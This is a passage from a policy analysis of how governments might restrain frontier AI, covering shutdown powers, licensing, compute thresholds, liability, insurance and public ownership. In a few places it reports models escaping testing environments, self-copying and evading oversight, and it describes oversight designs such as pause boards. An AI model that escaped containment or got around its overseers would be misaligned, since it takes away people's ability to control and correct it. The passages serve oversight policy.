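The United States has no comparable law written for AI. When the Commerce Department wanted to restrict two Anthropic models in June 2026, it used export controls, and the company shut both down for everyone. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government lacked both a trusted way to check the security concern and a proportionate remedy. He proposes a statutory agency to review the security of frontier models, with new emergency powers designed for AI, proper funding, safeguards against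 capture and a route towards mutual recognition with allied countries. Remedies should be proportionate so that officials would not have to choose between inaction and a complete ban.

Critics expect either the industry or whoever holds power to capture such an agency. Rasser replies that the present arrangement is already open to capture. The June order followed a warning that Amazon's chief executive passed to the Treasury secretary, and it is unclear whether anyone independent had checked the warning. This is a good argument for having a process, but it does not show that a new agency would resist the same pressures. That would probably depend on practical matters, such as who can dismiss the agency's head and whether the agency must publish reasons for its decisions.

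Anthropic also wants the government to be able to "block or deter" releases that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. An agency that can block a release can prevent the harm, but it may also stop a useful product by mistake. If the agency can only deter a release, the company still decides, and the effect depends on the penalty. Anthropic proposes penalties tied to global revenue that rise with repeated violations, which would make deterrence more credible than a fixed maximum of $1 million. It adds that policymakers could begin with a lighter approach and tighten it later. The rules would apply to Anthropic and to any rival big enough to meet the thresholds, but Anthropic may find them easier to follow than a competitor that had no part in writing them.

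Other proposals deal with models already in use. California's report recommends that companies prepare verified plans for shutting down their models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). In Congress, the bipartisan bill covered by Law360 would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems it considers capable of catastrophic harm.

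Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises shutdown proposals for not defining what evidence would justify an order, and asks who would have the authority to act and whether anyone has tested the procedure. The missing definition is a serious problem because a model can do damage in the hours officials spend arguing about whether a situation is catastrophic. A specific trigger, such as a model copying itself to computers outside the company's control, would be quicker to apply but would miss any emergency its drafters had not imagined. A workable law might therefore need both specific triggers and a general power with fast review by a court.

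A state shutdown order would also affect users far beyond the state. Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* that Congress should control frontier AI because the technology is central to national security and foreign relations. The White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws, but an override could leave companies with fewer duties if the federal replacement were weak. Anthropic opposes an override unless the federal law is at least as strong as the company's own framework.

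### Licensing of training or release

Under a licensing system, a developer needs an authority's permission before it acts. Neither state law works this way, nor do the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. From 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the regulator's costs before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. But the statement covers matters such as ownership, addresses and contacts, so the rule is closer to registering a business than to approving a product.

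A licence to train would allow the government to intervene earliest, but officials would have to judge a model that did not yet exist. An application to train Mythos Preview might not have mentioned its ability to attack software, because Anthropic had not planned it. A licence to release would give officials a finished model to test, but it would do nothing about accidents or theft before release.

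*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* suggests a scale of hazard levels with required safeguards at each, similar to the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. Federal agencies and the Department of Energy's national laboratories would publish the levels within six months. A licensing authority could use such a scale to decide which models need permission, and companies could no longer choose their own definition of danger. It is much less certain that experts could agree on the scale in six months, since AI has nothing as settled as the biology behind the biosafety levels.

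California's report comes closest to Amodei's speed limit. It recommends giving officials the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The cap would apply only to this way of developing AI, so companies would not need permission for every model. However, officials would have to decide how much human involvement would exempt a project.

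Licensing can also arise without a statute. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the Trump administration's unpublished framework for AI models as a de facto licensing system. Developers cannot easily follow or challenge rules they have not seen, and the public cannot tell whether officials apply them evenly.

### One company under five sets of rules

Suppose a company earns $600 million a year, all of it from AI, and trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is three times the computing threshold set by the EU and the one in Anthropic's proposal, but only 30% of the threshold in either state law.

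| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Threshold | Main requirement | Penalty | Is the company covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Over 10²⁶ FLOP; full duties above $500 million revenue | Publish a framework and follow it; report incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Similar, plus a disclosure statement | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No |
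| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | In force | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Test the model and reduce risks | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, if it offers the model in the EU |
| Anthropic's framework | Proposal | Over 10²⁵ FLOP, and over $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion AI research spending | Outside review; government may block or deter release | Tied to global revenue | Yes |
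| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Not passed | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Government evaluation before release | At least $1 million a day | No |

If the company sells only in the United States, no law in the table applies to this model. If it also sells in Europe, it must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The maximum fine would be the higher of €15 million and 3% of the company's $600 million turnover, or about $18 million.

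Anthropic's framework would require most of the same work, as well as a published safety framework, regular risk reports and an independent review. The company's revenue alone would bring it under the framework, whatever it spent on research. If its AI revenue fell to $400 million, the framework would cover it only if it spent more than $1 billion on research, but its European duties would stay the same.

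If the company trained the model with more than another 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the total would pass 10²⁶ and SB 53 would apply, even if all the extra computing went into fine-tuning. SB 53 also counts computing power that a developer intends to use, so a company that plans a run that large becomes a frontier developer when training starts. Rasser's agency and the Homeland Security bill might cover this company without any further training, because their coverage would depend on the danger a model poses.

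### Why computing thresholds go out of date

Computing power is a convenient trigger for oversight because developers can estimate it before training begins and officials can check it against records of chips and electricity. But it doesn't measure what a model can do, and developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less of it.

Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year. If a model needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, the example company could match its abilities with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP after about 21 months and still be outside SB 53. After 3.3 years, 10²⁵ FLOP would be enough. The real rate may be faster or slower, but any steady improvement eventually puts today's dangerous abilities below a fixed threshold.

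Distillation makes this happen sooner. A developer uses a large model's answers to train a smaller one, which can pick up many of the same skills with far less computing power. New York's original law covered models distilled from frontier models, but the 2026 amendments removed that provision. Both state laws also count only the computing power used to train and modify a model. A developer can get better results by letting a finished model work longer on each problem, and the extra computing power this uses does not count towards the threshold.

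A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. As chips improve and more companies can afford large training runs, it will apply to models that are ordinary by then. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier and broader AI bill in 2024, he objected that it applied strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in high-risk settings.

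Legislators knew that the thresholds would become outdated. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend new definitions every year from 2027, but these take effect only if the legislature adopts them. The European Commission can act faster, because it can itself change the threshold and can classify a smaller model as a systemic risk based on its abilities. The European design seems better, provided the Commission notices such models in time.

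OpenAI wants Congress to base national rules on models' capabilities, which would target danger more directly than a computing threshold. But the developer might be the only one able to test whether a model falls under such rules. A sensible compromise would be to require testing for models above a fairly low computing threshold. The test results would then determine what else the developer must do.

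Revenue thresholds spare small companies, but they also exempt any start-up that raises billions from investors and trains a powerful model before it sells anything. SB 53 would not treat such a start-up as a large developer. Anthropic's alternative test of $1 billion in research spending would cover the best-funded of these start-ups.

### Models that stay inside the company

Many of these rules take effect when a company offers a model to others, which is too late to address several risks. Before release, the developer can use the model to build a stronger one, a thief can steal it, or it can escape. The Governor of California's office cited dozens of recent incidents in which models got out of testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

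The two state laws partly address this. A developer's framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. California lets a company choose another reasonable schedule, whereas New York's regulator must agree to any change. The companies still carry out the assessments themselves. The summaries are confidential, which protects trade secrets and security but leaves the public relying on a few officials to notice a problem.

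The EU's AI Act applies mainly to models on the EU market. According to its preamble, a company that builds its own model into a product it sells has put the model on the market. The Act generally does not cover a model that the company uses only for internal work, as long as that work is not essential to a product and does not affect people's rights. A developer could therefore use its strongest model to speed up its own research for months before the Act's duties applied.

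The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has the same gap, since it requires evaluation only before deployment. Anthropic's framework covers some internal risks through risk reports and security rules for the whole development environment, but the power to block applies to deployment. California's recommendations would go further, with independent testing during training and a possible cap on self-improving systems. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also argue for verifiable, independently auditable constraints on both development and deployment.

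Examiners inside the company might be the most direct way to close the gap, because they could see a model months before its release. They would need access to some of the industry's most valuable files, so a government that sent them in would also have to prevent those files from leaking through them.

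## Why others prefer markets, existing law and voluntary cooperation

Licences, release tests and resident examiners would give officials some control over a model before it has harmed anyone. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, instead favours what he calls "permissionless innovation". According to the institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he thinks experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should deal with particular abuses.

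In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Thierer mainly opposes state ownership of AI companies, but he also objects to licensing and extensive official review. He describes markets as a process of discovery in which rival companies find out what works by trying it, and notes that some leading AI firms were unknown a few years ago. He expects that if officials decide which firms and designs deserve support, companies will put their effort into pleasing those officials. He favors "generally applicable regulations" instead, meaning laws that are not specific to AI.

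David Sacks, an AI investor and former White House "AI czar" who now co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, takes a similar view. In Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he credits permissionless innovation with America's success on the internet and says the country can win in AI the same way while "addressing risks in a targeted way". Much depends on what counts as a concrete threat, and a model that can break into fully patched software might already meet Thierer's test.

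### Whether regulators know enough

Developers know their models better than officials do, and users discover things that developers missed. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, uses this to argue against approving AI models as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. Trials can measure a drug's risks because its chemical properties are fixed, but a language model can receive an almost unlimited range of requests, and even its developers cannot predict or eliminate all its errors. Lyons concludes that an official certificate could reduce some risks but would give a false sense of security.

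Rules written early can also lock in a bad guess. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that within months the Chinese start-up DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind R1, a leading reasoning model at the time. That figure excludes earlier experiments, but the threshold would still have looked badly placed, and changing it would have required another bill.

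Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions. They would also require companies to report to officials, so that officials are better informed. A rule proposed under President Biden, and later abandoned, would have required about five companies to email the Commerce Department every few months.

Lyons praises Anthropic for discovering Mythos Preview's hacking ability in its own tests and holding the model back. But this example also supports the case for regulation, because it shows that testing before release can reveal a particular danger, even if no test can prove a model safe. A regulator could require the same tests of a company less inclined to run them.

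### Who can afford to comply

If complying with a set of rules cost every developer $10 million a year, a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend 10% of its revenue on compliance. Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*), would spend less than 0.02%. Lyons says economists were therefore less surprised than most people when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate for federal licensing in 2023. Sacks accuses Amodei of seeking rules that only Anthropic could easily meet.

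Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the largest developers and exempt smaller ones. The $500 million revenue threshold in California and New York would spare this start-up the heaviest duties. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) recommends laws that regulate large developers as companies rather than particular models or uses. Kahn accepts that big restaurant chains can probably follow food-safety rules more easily than small restaurants, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

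Exempting small companies does not fully protect open-weight models. In Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026), Sacks warns that voluntary safety standards could become compulsory and put open models at a disadvantage. Since a developer cannot monitor or recall downloaded copies, a rule requiring either would effectively ban publishing the models it covered. Some advocates of regulation would accept such a ban for the most dangerous models.

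### What delay costs

A regulator can expect public anger if it approves a dangerous product, but if it holds back a useful one, the people who would have benefited may never know. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* uses the FDA as a warning. The agency approved 46 new drugs in 2025, about as many as ten years earlier, although the number of experimental drugs in testing had risen from around 11,000 a year before the pandemic to more than 14,000. These figures are suggestive at best, because trials take years and companies may have been testing more drugs that did not work.

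Delaying an AI model's release may also delay the discovery of security flaws. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (Londoño, 2026) recounts how OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 after a reported White House request. Researchers later used a version of that model to find the PHP flaws. Nobody can say whether an earlier release would have exposed them sooner, so this possible harm is easy to overlook. But the delay also kept the model from attackers. Giving a model to selected defenders first, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing, can secure some of the benefit without a general release.

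### Power to stop a model as political power

An official who can block a dangerous model might also block one because the president dislikes its maker. Thierer's R Street Institute essay cites American broadcasting, where the head of the Federal Communications Commission has threatened stations' licences over their coverage. AI models produce text and images, so similar threats could influence what millions of people read. Sacks considers frontier AI "too powerful to centralize" and says Amodei considers it too powerful to distribute.

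However, the export-control order against Anthropic in June 2026 showed that a government can have this power without any law on AI. Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, opposes FDA-style approval but considers the White House's informal system worse in some ways, because a formal regime would at least have to give public reasons and allow appeals. To guard against political abuse, he asks Congress for a statute that covers only significant risks and puts clear limits on officials.

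### What would restrain companies instead

Much existing law applies after something has gone wrong. Negligence law makes a company pay for harm caused by its carelessness. Product liability covers harm from defective products, often without proof of carelessness, although it is unsettled how far an AI model counts as a product. Consumer law punishes companies that mislead their customers. California's public nuisance suit against OpenAI also relies on older law.

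Laws against misleading investors can also lead companies to disclose information. In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reported the prospectus's warning that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But disclosing a risk to investors does not oblige a company to reduce it.

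Voluntary technical standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, may carry legal weight. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not merely by what is common in the industry. So even if every developer skipped a recommended test, a victim could argue that they were all careless.

Voluntary testing could uncover a danger earlier. According to an analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, an executive order in June 2026 told agencies to design a framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was a "covered frontier model" and give officials access to it. In remarks carried by NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), Sacks praised the order for expressly forbidding a new licensing system. However, companies that expect bad results have the most reason not to take part.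 An article in Just Security, a national security journal, calls the planned government benchmark for dangerous cyber abilities a sturdy foundation but treats the scheme's non-binding status as a drawback.

Some opponents of licensing distrust even voluntary review. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics warned in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that such review could turn into gatekeeping that favours established companies.

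### How liability would restrain a developer

The prospect of paying damages gives a company a reason to take care, as another Lawfare article explains. Liability also partly solves the problem of ignorant regulators, because officials don't have to decide in advance which precautions work. A company that expects to pay for accidents will look for the cheapest way to prevent them. Lawsuits can also force it to hand over internal documents. Seven families brought some of the earliest cases in November 2025, alleging that developers' chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide, according to AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026).

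The incentive weakens when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". For example, a company worth $5 billion, counting everything its owners could lose, might have a finished model with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. Another three months of testing would cost $200 million and halve that chance.

The tests would prevent $500 million of expected damage (0.5% of $100 billion), so they are well worth their cost to society. But the company cannot lose more than $5 billion. Testing saves it only $25 million in expected damages (0.5% of $5 billion), and it does better financially by releasing the model at once. The result depends on how much is at stake:

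| Amount available to pay victims | Expected saving from testing | Cheaper choice for the company |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $25 million | Release now |
| $25 billion | $125 million | Release now |
| $40 billion | $200 million | No difference |
| $100 billion | $500 million | Test first |

Compulsory insurance helps because the company pays the premium before any disaster, while it still has money. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that commercial insurers will cover a single company for at most $20 billion. If this company had to buy that much cover, victims could claim up to $25 billion from the insurance and the company's own assets. An insurer that could price the risk accurately would charge $100 million less if the company ran the tests. With the $25 million saving on its own assets, the company would save $125 million, which is still less than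 the $200 million the tests cost.

The largest developers are much richer than the company in this example. Trout considered it extremely unlikely that a $20 billion judgment would bankrupt Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. Anthropic was much smaller when he wrote, but by October 2026 it had about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, and if it went bankrupt, its suppliers might compete with victims for whatever was left.

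Some disasters would exceed even these resources. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* considers an AI system that kills a million people. At $13 million per life, roughly the value US transport officials use to assess safety rules, the loss would be $13 trillion, more than 13 times the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in May. Limited assets are therefore a problem for small developers in many accidents and for every developer in the worst ones.

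One proposal, also in Lawfare, would make frontier companies jointly cover any damages that one of them could not pay. They would then have a reason to watch each other, but a careful company would have to pay for a reckless competitor's mistakes.

### When the cause is unclear or a criminal does the damage

Even a wealthy company pays damages only if somebody can win a case against it. Suppose criminals use an AI model to exploit the PHP flaws and shut down a hospital. The criminals are probably abroad or unable to pay, so the hospital considers suing the developer. The hospital must find out which model they used and show that the attack would have failed without it. In a negligence case, it must also show that the developer was careless. The developer may have records of the criminals' requests, but not if they downloaded an open-weight model and ran it themselves.

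The developer can also argue that the criminals, who acted deliberately, were the real cause of the harm. That defence is weaker if the developer should have foreseen what they did. A developer that had published warnings about this kind of misuse would find it hard to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer vaguer warnings.

If victims have only a 50% chance of winning, every saving in the table halves. The company would then need $80 billion at stake, instead of $40 billion, before testing paid for itself.

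Strict liability would remove part of this difficulty by making developers pay for harm even if they had been careful. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, proposes applying it to catastrophes caused by frontier developers in its model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). Noema compares frontier AI with blasting and keeping wild animals, for which courts have long imposed strict liability. But victims would still have to prove what caused the harm. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) warns that strict liability could leave potential victims worse off if it raised the cost of insuring them by more than the extra safety was worth.

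### Whether insurers can act as regulators

Insurers have commercial reasons to make their customers safer. As the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) explains, lower risks let an insurer offer cheaper policies and reduce its payouts. Car insurers offer safety training and devices that monitor driving. An AI insurer could similarly inspect a developer and refuse cover until it fixed a weakness. Trout also lists ways this goes wrong, including insurers that charge too little to win customers and safety checks that become box-ticking.

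Many insurers have instead been withdrawing coverage for AI risks. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies, and the regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. *The coverage gap* reported that WR Berkley proposed excluding claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

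According to the economics site EconoFact, insurers lack reliable records of AI accidents from which to predict losses, and they fear very large claims. They also depend on accidents happening separately. A company can insure thousands of houses in different towns because they are unlikely to burn down together, but thousands of businesses may use the same AI model, and one fault could harm them all on the same day. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* that insurers cannot afford such correlated losses. The article puts OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks at up to $300 million, though one person familiar with the policy called that figure much too high. Even $300 million is 1.5% of Trout's $20 billion ceiling.

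Anthropic's prospectus warned that a catastrophe could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). The company's insurance had already failed to cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, 2026).

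Trout, who works for an AI insurer, still sees considerable potential for insurance to reduce catastrophic risks. But he doesn't expect the right market to form by itself, so he wants the government to require cover for catastrophes and encourage a specialised insurer, ideally one that the developers own together. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) also proposes government measures to build an AI insurance market. Insurance may therefore work better alongside regulation than in place of it.

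### What nuclear power shows

Opponents of prior control often cite civil nuclear power. As Winter and Bullock summarise the argument, excessive regulation made reactors too expensive, and the fossil fuels burned instead caused air pollution that probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. If this is right, safety rules led to far more deaths than they prevented.

Licensing added to the cost of building American nuclear reactors. For decades an electricity company needed one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it. Regulators could change their requirements in between, so builders sometimes had to redo finished work while paying interest on billions of dollars of debt. The owner of the Shoreham plant near New York spent about $6 billion on a reactor that never entered commercial service, largely because state and local officials would not support an evacuation plan.

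But researchers have found other causes. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising workers. The cost of the concrete and steel building around the reactor more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. The causes are hard to separate because stricter rules can require more supervision.

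Electricity companies had begun cancelling reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, as demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis and high interest rates made long projects costlier. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, blame nuclear power's decline on a loss of public trust, which they trace to fear of radiation and the association with nuclear weapons. By their count, nuclear power caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years.

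Two comparisons suggest that having a licensing system was not decisive. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), found that costs rose much less in many other countries and fell in some, including South Korea, although those countries also licensed reactors. In the United States, the builders of two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia received a combined licence to build and operate them in 2012, but the reactors opened about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate of $14 billion. Design problems, trouble with the supply of parts and inexperienced builders all contributed.

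The strongest lesson for AI is probably to avoid changing the rules halfway through a project. The effects of delay are harder to compare. A reactor can run for 60 years, so a few months' wait matters little by itself, but an AI model may have a better rival within those months. But a developer can change a model far more cheaply than a builder can change a concrete wall. The safety record doesn't carry over well either. Those 11 deaths occurred under strict regulation, and nobody can copy a reactor and send it to a criminal, as they could with a model. Winter and Bullock add that even people who want looser rules for power stations would not let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. A frontier model is partly like a power station and partly like a weapon, so neither comparison fits it exactly.

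Nuclear power is also an awkward example for those who would rely on liability and private insurance. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), companies in the 1950s were reluctant to build reactors because one accident could ruin them, and private insurers would cover only $50 million to $65 million per reactor. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required operators to buy private insurance, committed government money to larger losses and capped the total victims could claim. Later amendments made all reactor owners share the cost of a major accident.

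Trout recommended a similar arrangement for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Developers alone would be liable for catastrophes, even if they had not been careless, up to a cap set well above what they could pay themselves, and they would have to carry insurance. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns that people may disagree about what counts as an insurable AI incident, which is much less obvious than a damaged reactor. The 1957 law also suggests that liability is politically vulnerable. The threat of ruin restrained the nuclear companies, but Congress reduced it because it wanted reactors, and a government anxious to lead in AI could do the same for developers.

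## The case for public ownership or a state programme

Regulation and liability discourage companies from rushing by making it more expensive. But a company still earns more by releasing a model early if it expects to escape the penalty, and it can spend part of its profits lobbying for weaker rules. Supporters of public ownership therefore want the state to own the most capable models, or direct the work that produces them, so that the people in charge do not profit from rushing.

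The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, attacks a bill that Anthropic drafted. The bill would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Ackerman reads this as permission for any smaller harm, which is unfair because ordinary criminal and civil law would still apply. But by drafting the bill, Anthropic is helping to decide when the government may stop it.

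### What a single owner would change

In the two-company game, a single owner who kept both companies' earnings would tell both to be careful, so no fine would be needed. Together the companies earn 6 if both are careful, 5 if only one is, and 4 if neither is.

A private monopoly would make the same choice, so this benefit comes from having a single owner, public or private. A state might also count losses that a monopolist would ignore, such as a hospital's losses when criminals use the model to attack it. If the state owned only company A, though, company B would still earn 1 more by going fast, whatever A did.

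The same table can describe two countries that each own all their developers. If the governments seek military advantage instead of profit, each may gain by going fast whatever the other does, and no higher authority can fine them. State weapons laboratories did not compete for customers, but they still built thermonuclear bombs when governments asked for them. Public ownership could therefore remove commercial pressure without producing restraint, so a claim that it does both needs evidence for each.

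### Taking over the companies

Ackerman wants the government to seize the AI companies without compensating their owners. Some readers thought his column proposed a bailout, and one pointed to the large sums France paid when it nationalised industries in the 1980s. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and says its ownership is a question of sovereignty. He would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence.

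The reach of that law is uncertain. According to Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, it lets the executive control the distribution of essential materials and services and compel companies to accept defence contracts. The government might reserve so much computing power for its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model, which would come close to nationalisation without a change of ownership. Lawyers dispute whether a president could do this without Congress or the courts. Confiscating the companies outright would also be expensive, because the US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property, and Anthropic alone could cost nearly $1 trillion.

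A president who seized the companies under this Act would presumably also decide when to halt their work. Seizure does not by itself create a body to oversee the government as owner, so Congress and the courts would oversee the programme as they do any other.

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed taking half of each large AI company into public ownership. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes a one-time tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. A public fund would hold the shares. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a seven-member commission would vote the shares to block harmful decisions. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would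 confirm them.

Sanders told NPR, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, that the public would then be able to "say no" to harmful projects. But shareholders normally elect directors and vote on mergers, not on product releases, so the commission would probably have to work through the directors it helped elect. Half the votes is enough to block a proposal, but not to pass one that all the other shareholders oppose.

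The commission would also have financial reasons to let companies develop AI quickly. Sanders's office expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion and to pay out 5% a year, or $350 billion, about $1,000 for each American. The fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Since the fund would own only half the stock, companies would have to pay about $700 billion a year in total dividends. Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms make no profit. If households came to rely on the payments, a commission that delayed a lucrative model would have to justify the smaller payments to voters.

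Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that ownership would give the government a reason to make sure the companies never failed. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, but a later Congress could change that. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*, reports that David Sacks called the plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation.

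### Public AI beside private companies

A less drastic proposal is to leave the companies in private hands and build a public alternative. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 paper from Vanderbilt University, Sitaraman and Pascal want the US government to build data centres, organise public data, train models and hire its own experts. Private developers would operate under rules like those for public utilities. For example, the rules might require a cloud company to serve all customers on equal terms, or bar it from developing models.

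The agency that ran a public model could halt it and would answer to Congress as other agencies do. It would have no power over private models unless another law granted it, so its contribution to restraint would be indirect. Sitaraman and Pascal expect in-house experts to judge companies' products and contracts more accurately. A government with its own models would also depend less on the firms it regulates, and might be more willing to shut down a private model that its agencies did not need.

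But some supporters of public AI want wide access more than restraint. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) proposes public support so that researchers and local communities can build and adapt competitive models. It acknowledges that open models are often less safe than closed ones, since safety work needs sustained funding that volunteers and underfunded organisations lack. Public money could fund that work, but a public body, like a company, could not recall copies of a dangerous model after publishing it.

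Tan and colleagues also describe how European countries used public supercomputers to train models for their own languages. The models worked, but the projects divided the available computing power so finely that none could build a frontier model. A public option on that scale would put little competitive pressure on the leading companies.

### A single national project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every cognitive task. The government would direct such a programme, but because its stated purpose was speed, those in charge would have no particular reason to order a halt.

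Hastings-Woodhouse describes how a US government AI project could be made to stop, without taking a position on whether the US should centralise AI development. Congress would create a board of technical experts with legal power to approve or refuse major steps, such as training a new model or giving a system wider permissions. At each checkpoint, the developers would have to make a positive case that the next step was safe. Both technical staff and project leaders could trigger an emergency pause.

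The board can't stop a danger it doesn't know about, so technical teams would report to it regularly, for instance every quarter, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list of dangerous ones. They would also report each time "effective compute", which counts better training methods as well as extra hardware, grew by a set multiple. In 2025 OpenAI's framework required tests at every doubling, and Anthropic's at every fourfold increase. If effective compute grew 64-fold, OpenAI's rule would trigger six rounds of tests and Anthropic's three. Teams would have to report at a lower level of danger than the one that triggers a pause, so that the board has time to act.

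For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies set up to get urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, it cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Staff who disagreed with a decision could object anonymously through a representative. Internal auditors would check the project's risk management, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe.

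This plan gives much more attention to stopping than the others do, and a regulator could apply most of it to private companies. Its weak point is the board's independence. A president who could dismiss the members, or fill the board with people eager to win a race, would control the decision to stop as well as the decision to push ahead.

### A partnership among allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes sharing control among several governments. The United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together at heavily guarded facilities. They would start with a pilot, increase its funding as it succeeded, merge the remaining projects into it and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield thinks such a project could be safer, more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a single state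 or by large technology companies.

The partners would own the work jointly. National regulators could refuse permission for a training run, and an international agency would check that each country enforced the rules. Countries and companies would have a reason to join because members would get access to advanced chips.

Belfield also expected rising costs to push developers together. He projected that by 2030 the largest training run could use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and need a five-gigawatt data centre, with cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. But Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, which suggests that the leading companies may never need a public partner's money.

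### Gradual control, or soft nationalisation

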